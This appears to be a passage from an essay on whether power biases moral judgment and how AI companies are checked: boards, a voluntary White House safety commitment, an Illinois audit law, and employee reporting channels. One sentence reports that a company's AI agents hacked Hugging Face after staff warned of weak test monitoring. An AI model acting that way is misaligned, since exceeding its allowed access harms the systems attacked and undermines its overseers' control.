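In *Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress* (2014), Elizabeth Anderson uses the history of Britain's abolition of slavery to make the stronger claim that power itself biases moral reasoning. Arguments against slavery had long existed, and its defenders always found replies. Anderson thinks that people in power seldom correct such errors by reasoning among themselves, and that they need a challenge from outside, especially from the people they dominate, through petitions, protest and open resistance. By demanding freedom, enslaved people also gave evidence against the claim that they were content in slavery or unfit for freedom.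 Emancipation then tested predictions about how freed people would live and work.

The history is a good reason to listen to the people a decision harms, but it doesn't separate the effect of power from other causes. Slaveholders had enormous power over others, but they also had a large financial stake in keeping it, and that stake alone might have been enough to corrupt their judgment. People who challenge those in power can also be mistaken. Almost everyone now agrees who was right in the case Anderson chose, but a government facing protests over AI has no such agreement to guide it.

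One reply to both philosophers is that experts may know more than the public. Whether that settles the matter depends on how biased the experts are. If a group's judgments lean consistently in one direction and also contain random errors, then

typical error = √(lean² + random error²)

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI experts lean 4 points towards their own interests and have a random error of 6, which together give a typical error of 7.2. A public panel with opposed interests might have no overall lean but know less, with a random error of 10. The experts would be the better judges. But if the sole right to decide raised their lean from 4 points to 12, their typical error would be 13.4 and the panel would do better. Whether the public should trust experts to rule alone could therefore depend on how much sole control amplifies their lean.

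Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and experts work out the means. A public body might decide how much risk from AI is acceptable, for instance, and leave engineers to measure it. But aims and means are hard to separate. A lender's seemingly technical choice between two measures of fairness also determines which applicants get loans.

Majorities are biased too, as Mill feared when he imagined labourers taxing savings. In an earlier invented example, people in role A thought A should receive 54 out of 100, while people in role B thought A should receive 46. If 60 per cent of voters were As, averaging all the answers would give A 50.8 and remove most of the bias, but a simple majority vote would give A the full 54 that the As favoured. Christiano accepts that a majority has no authority to take away other people's basic rights. That limit protects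 minorities from the worst decisions but not from slightly unfair ones.

Sharing control can also make each person less careful. This seemed to happen in Maaser and Stratmann's committee experiment and in Klockmann and colleagues' algorithm experiment. Recording each member's vote and reasons might help, but neither experiment tested that.

Rode and Le Menestrel's experiment is still the best evidence that shared control makes views of fairness less self-serving. Less evidence supports rotating control. People who expect to lose the right to decide might set fairer rules because they will soon have to live under them, or they might take what they can while their turn lasts.

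### Who checks the AI companies

The boards of AI companies can dismiss chief executives where no founder controls the votes, although OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and could not keep him out. Directors are also responsible for the company's success, so on many questions they have the same stake as the executives.

A newer arrangement relies on the same boards. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the main steps are that each company would introduce internal controls, work with an independent external auditor to check them, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The companies were already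 taking some of these steps or had promised to.

Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

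Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority will receive the auditors' reports. The research on accountability gives this objection some support, because executives usually know what their own directors think. But a board committee could be useful if it heard concerns that managers had dismissed. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI employees warned of poor monitoring during tests months before the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They were reportedly told that testing had to keep up with the release schedule. A committee would be unlikely to hear such a warning if it received only polished summaries from management.

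A government body would not automatically be a better audience. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the US government's AI safety centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, are reporting informally to a White House office. Trump had promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology, so the staff know what at least one important reader wants. People in this situation tend to drift towards their audience's view, though this doesn't show that the staff have changed any findings.

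The Illinois law, passed in 2026, goes further than the White House commitment. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The annual audits begin in 2028 and apply to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

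Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking for security. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, with any redactions needed to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

These rules reduce the auditor's stake but don't remove it. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit provisions don't stop it from hiring a more lenient one the next year. The audit mainly checks whether the developer has met its legal duties, including compliance with its own framework. The auditor must also assess internal controls, but could still find a developer compliant with a framework that suited the developer better than the public. The framework covers only catastrophic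 risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, and not questions about prices, personal data or political neutrality.

The law deals more easily with lies than with self-serving bias. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption rightly protects honest mistakes, but it may also protect an executive who sincerely holds a convenient view, if the evidence is ambiguous enough to make that view defensible.

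Another part of the law is closer to Anderson's idea of a challenge from below. Large developers must let employees who work on serious safety risks report concerns anonymously, give those who do monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Directors may therefore hear from people with less power than the managers who usually brief them. Customers and others affected by the models have no equivalent channel to the board, although the public can report serious incidents to the state.

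Fines cannot exceed $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for later ones. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes, so publishing an embarrassing audit might hurt it more than the fine.

Developers can ask the public for input on the rules their AI systems should follow, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. This brings in people with no financial stake in the developer, but the company still makes the final decision.

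| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Who receives the findings | What could force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Directors | The board | Directors can dismiss executives, unless a founder controls the votes |
| White House commitment | An internal team and an auditor hired by the company | A committee of the company's board | The White House has announced no enforcement mechanism |
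| Illinois law, from 2028 | An auditor hired by the company | The public and the state, with redactions | The attorney general can seek civil penalties |
| Public input into behaviour rules | Members of the public | The company | The company decides |

No study appears to have measured whether any of these arrangements changes how AI leaders judge the common good. The evaluation of the Anthropic exercise compared two models, not the opinions of the people who trained them. The companies' first White House deadlines have not arrived yet, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away.

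That delay gives researchers time to record how developers judge risks before the audits begin. The researchers could then test a version of the audit that follows Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. For some release decisions, chosen at random, a company's staff would learn before assessing the model that they would have to explain their reasoning to an expert they hadn't met. For the rest, staff would follow the usual procedure. Staff and independent experts would rate the same risks from 0 to 100, using the same evidence. If staff ratings averaged 12 points below the independent ones under the usual procedure, but only 7 points below when staff expected to face the expert, the check would have narrowed the gap by 5 points.
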